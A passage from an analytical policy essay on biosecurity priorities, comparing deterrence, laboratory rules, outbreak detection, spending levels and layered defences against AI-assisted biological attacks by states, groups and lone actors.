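Threats of punishment also deter only those who fear it, as most governments do. The participants at Livermore singled out North Korea as a partial exception. They thought it likely to use biological weapons in a large war to offset its military weakness, and a regime that expects to lose such a war has less to fear from retaliation. Graham and colleagues therefore want deterrence tailored to particular actors and types of attack.

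Guerra, who led a RAND study of defences against AI-assisted attacks, sees preparation for outbreaks as a way of making an attack pointless. The Belfer Center's title refers to the same idea. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) recommends putting a layered system in place before it is certain that people can make weapons with AI. The argument for deterrence seems strongest for a state with a limited military aim, which would gain little from an outbreak that its enemy could contain. An apocalyptic group might attack anyway, in which case preparation would save lives but would not have deterred the attack.

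### Laboratory rules and limits on risky research

Laboratory accidents are in some ways the easiest of these problems to regulate, because the people involved are known, mostly want to be safe, and depend on institutions that can lose their funding. Klotz could identify only 14 institutions where the research that worries him most took place, compared with the 20 million science and engineering graduates in GovAI's model of lone attackers.

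The United States has nonetheless found it hard to settle on rules. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy requiring extra review of experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous. President Trump's order of May 2025, which also dealt with DNA screening, ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. It also suspended federal funding for such research in the United States until a new policy was ready. Violators could lose access to grants for up to five years. The National Institutes of Health asked scientists to identify work that might be affected.

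Officials had 120 days to replace the 2024 policy but missed the September 2025 deadline. They also had 180 days to propose how to cover research that receives no federal money. In August 2026, the Belfer Center was still calling for a single framework, set in law, for high-risk research and the resources to carry it out.

Supporters of the pause argued that a few experiments put the whole world at risk and that scientists should not be the judges of their own work. Many scientists agreed that some experiments needed closer control but objected that the definition was so broad it could cover ordinary research on drug resistance or vaccines. The disagreement is hard to resolve because nobody can say in advance exactly what an experiment will produce, so a rule broad enough to catch all the dangerous work would also stop a good deal of safe work.

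Safety rules and limits on research address different parts of the risk. Better training and equipment make workers less likely to become infected, while a ban on a type of experiment removes a pathogen that could have escaped. By Klotz's figures, halving either the infection rate or the number of laboratories doing the riskiest work would cut the expected harm by about half. But a pause in American funding covers only the laboratories that receive that funding, and the total risk could rise if the work moves to a country with weaker oversight.

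Neither approach does much about a government's secret weapons programme, even though leaks may be the main way such a programme endangers the world. Any safety officers in the programme answer to the people who want the weapons. The ban on such programmes is probably more useful here than any laboratory safety rule.

### Defences that don't depend on the cause

A hospital patient with a new disease needs the same treatment whether it came from a bat, a laboratory or a terrorist. The case for detection, vaccines and protective equipment therefore depends little on which actors pose the greatest threat, and these measures also help against natural pandemics.

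The Belfer Center gives most of its attention to detecting and responding to outbreaks. Only six of its 22 main recommendations concern prevention. It proposes mandatory nationwide monitoring of wastewater, using genetic sequencing that can detect any pathogen, including ones nobody was looking for. A trust fund would pay for the monitoring over several years, with money released automatically in an emergency. The Center also proposes permanent clinical trial teams at major hospitals and a reserve of private laboratories and factories that the government could call on in a crisis, modelled on the arrangement by which American airlines lend planes to the military.

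Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow quickly. If each infected person infects two others, an outbreak found three rounds of infection earlier is one eighth the size.

Vaccines are not enough, because cases can double many times before one is ready. The American biodefence strategy of 2022 aimed to develop a vaccine within 100 days. If cases double every five days, they double 20 times in that period, and an unchecked outbreak that began with one case would by then be producing about a million new cases every five days. Real outbreaks slow down as people react, but other measures are still needed to hold the disease back until the vaccine arrives. Masks and cleaner indoor air can do that even before anyone has identified the pathogen, as long as it spreads through the air and enough people have the equipment.

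Some analysts doubt that one system can serve every purpose. Mauroni quotes the RAND scientist Junaid Nabi as saying that American policy confuses natural pandemics with deliberate attacks. Nabi argues that targets such as the 100-day vaccine assume a pathogen evolved naturally, whereas an attacker might choose one to defeat the available tests and treatments. This is a fair objection to relying on existing drugs and tests, but it is weaker against masks or monitoring that doesn't depend on a list of known pathogens. It also applies only to the most capable attackers, since a careless worker or a novice would be unlikely to release anything so carefully designed.

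The American biosecurity system has been shrinking. Graham and colleagues write that the government has stood down several biosecurity bodies, including the White House office that coordinated them. The United States has also left the World Health Organization. Many experts consulted for the workshop thought the country was more vulnerable to biological threats than ever. These cuts weaken the defence against amateurs, small groups and states alike, so no change in the estimate of which is most dangerous would justify them.

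### What the spending figures show

Public budgets rarely distinguish between biological threats from terrorists, states and accidents. Britain's 2023 Biological Security Strategy put government spending at about £1.5 billion a year for natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks together. In 2022 the Biden administration asked Congress for $88 billion over five years for pandemic preparedness and biodefence, but Congress never provided most of it. Both totals are broken down by what the money buys, so they don't show how officials ranked the actors.

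Nabi cites US spending of more than $500 million on tracking the genetics of pathogens and almost $10 billion on expanding the national stockpile of medical supplies, and Mauroni repeats both figures. Nabi thinks such spending is designed for natural pandemics and leaves too little for monitoring DNA orders and tracing the source of an attack. Mauroni, by contrast, thinks a future natural pandemic is much more likely than a terrorist attack with an engineered virus and deserves more money. Stockpiles cost a lot because they contain physical goods for millions of people, while DNA screening is mostly software and staff. If one budget is 20 times as large as another, that is therefore weak evidence that anyone considers one threat 20 times as serious.

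The clearest sign of neglect is the budget of the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention has a permanent staff of about four and costs roughly $2 million a year. The organisation that enforces the equivalent treaty on chemical weapons has about 500 staff and a budget of more than €80 million, much of it for inspections. The difference reflects the decision in 2001 not to have inspectors for biology, so it shows that governments expect little of the treaty, but not that they are unworried about the weapons.

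Another way to judge spending is to estimate the value of the risk it removes. GovAI valued the extra deaths in its AI scenario at about $100 billion a year, so a safeguard that removed only 1% of the added risk would be worth $1 billion a year. The estimate could easily be ten times too high, but the safeguard would still be worth $100 million a year. Nobody has done this calculation as carefully for laboratory accidents, which may be one reason accident prevention has fewer advocates who have a budget. CNAS, which argues for more attention to accidents, thought in 2024 that states were unlikely to mount large biological attacks in the near term.

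### Which measures should come first

Montague would put intelligence gathering ahead of access controls such as DNA screening. He believes that only a well-funded and malicious organisation could develop a catastrophic new agent, and he expects such an organisation to get round any control on supplies easily. He would rather malicious buyers used ordinary suppliers, where their purchases leave a trail. He also argues that access controls slow the scientists who will develop vaccines and treatments, and so keep the world vulnerable for longer.

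In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, ASB attributes about 80% of the worst risk to non-state attackers and would put access controls first. If many people would attempt a catastrophe once they had the means, keeping the means from them matters more than finding the few large organisations that Montague has in mind.

Montague and ASB disagree mostly about the attacker. Both could accept that screening stops some weak actors and few strong ones. Montague thinks the weak actors could never have caused a catastrophe, at least with a new pathogen, while ASB thinks technology will soon let them cause one. For epidemics at the lower thresholds, where a known pathogen might be enough, Montague's argument gives much less reason to drop screening.

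The two approaches also conflict less than Montague suggests. A supplier that checks its customers produces records that an intelligence agency would want, if it reports suspicious orders. Intelligence, the strategy he prefers, has also failed against large targets before. He expects a catastrophic weapon to require a project too big to hide, but the Soviet Union hid most of a much bigger one for nearly two decades, and American intelligence overlooked Aum Shinrikyo.

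In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that the focus on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" has led AI companies to neglect states, terrorist groups and weapons that don't spread. Making a chemical weapon or an explosive takes different steps from making a virus, so a model that passes a safety test for viruses might still help someone make the other weapons. Hersman and Nelson want separate tests, and partnerships in which governments share classified intelligence about threats and companies share what they know about suspicious users. Mauroni doubts that such partnerships will ever happen.

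Part of this argument is about what to count. Chemical weapons and explosives kill people far more often than biological weapons do, but they could not kill 100 million. Someone who cares only about the largest disasters could accept everything Hersman and Nelson write about those weapons and still concentrate on viruses. Their argument that smaller plots give warning should matter more to that person. Someone who asks an AI model about explosives today may ask about pathogens next year, and a system that reacts only to signs of a catastrophe would miss him. Their point about states is also stronger than the one about chemicals, because a state could cause a pandemic, and a powerful actor was the most likely perpetrator in Nelson's own 2020 model.

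The August 2026 RAND study led by Guerra tries to cover the whole range of attackers (summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue*, 2026). It sorts them into six profiles, from an individual with few resources to a state whose science rivals America's, and proposes nine defences in four classes: controlling information, controlling materials, detecting misuse and deterring attacks. Lone attackers are easier to block than to deter, while states are easier to deter than to block.

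Layering weak defences can stop most attackers, but it works less well against a state that can evade most of the layers. Suppose that each of nine defences stops 30% of the attackers who reach it. If the defences work independently, about 4% of attackers (0.7⁹) get past all nine. A state that is immune to seven of them has a 49% chance (0.7²) of getting past the other two. Like the steps of a risk chain, the defences are unlikely to be independent, even for weaker attackers.

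A rich group that wants the end of the world would probably be the hardest case for this system, because its money would help it get past the controls and the threat of punishment might not deter it. Montague most fears a similar organisation, and the best remaining defence is to find it in time, as he recommends. RAND suggests pooling the warning signs that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies each see separately, and Hersman and Nelson want much the same thing. Together, those signs might reveal a pattern that looks like noise to each organisation alone.

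The study covers only attacks about ten times as bad as COVID-19 or worse, and concentrates on preventing a release. It does not cover accidents. RAND's earlier ranking, *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development*, judged safeguards by feasibility as well as impact. Its seven priorities include better enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment, which could start sooner than a new system. The hardest of the study's nine defences would take more than four years to build, and several would be weaker if the United States acted alone.

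The importance of the choice of estimate depends on what each measure can achieve. Suppose one programme would halve the risk from non-state attackers and another would halve the risk from civilian laboratory accidents. On ASB's shares, the first would remove 40% of the total risk and the second 2.5%, making the first worth 16 times as much. If the risk were instead divided in proportion to the numbers of events that superforecasters expected at the 1,000-death threshold in the 2022 tournament, the first would remove about 19% and the second about 13%, making the first worth only 1.5 times as much. The laboratory programme would then be better value if it cost less than two thirds as much as the other, which it might, since it would deal with a few hundred known institutions.
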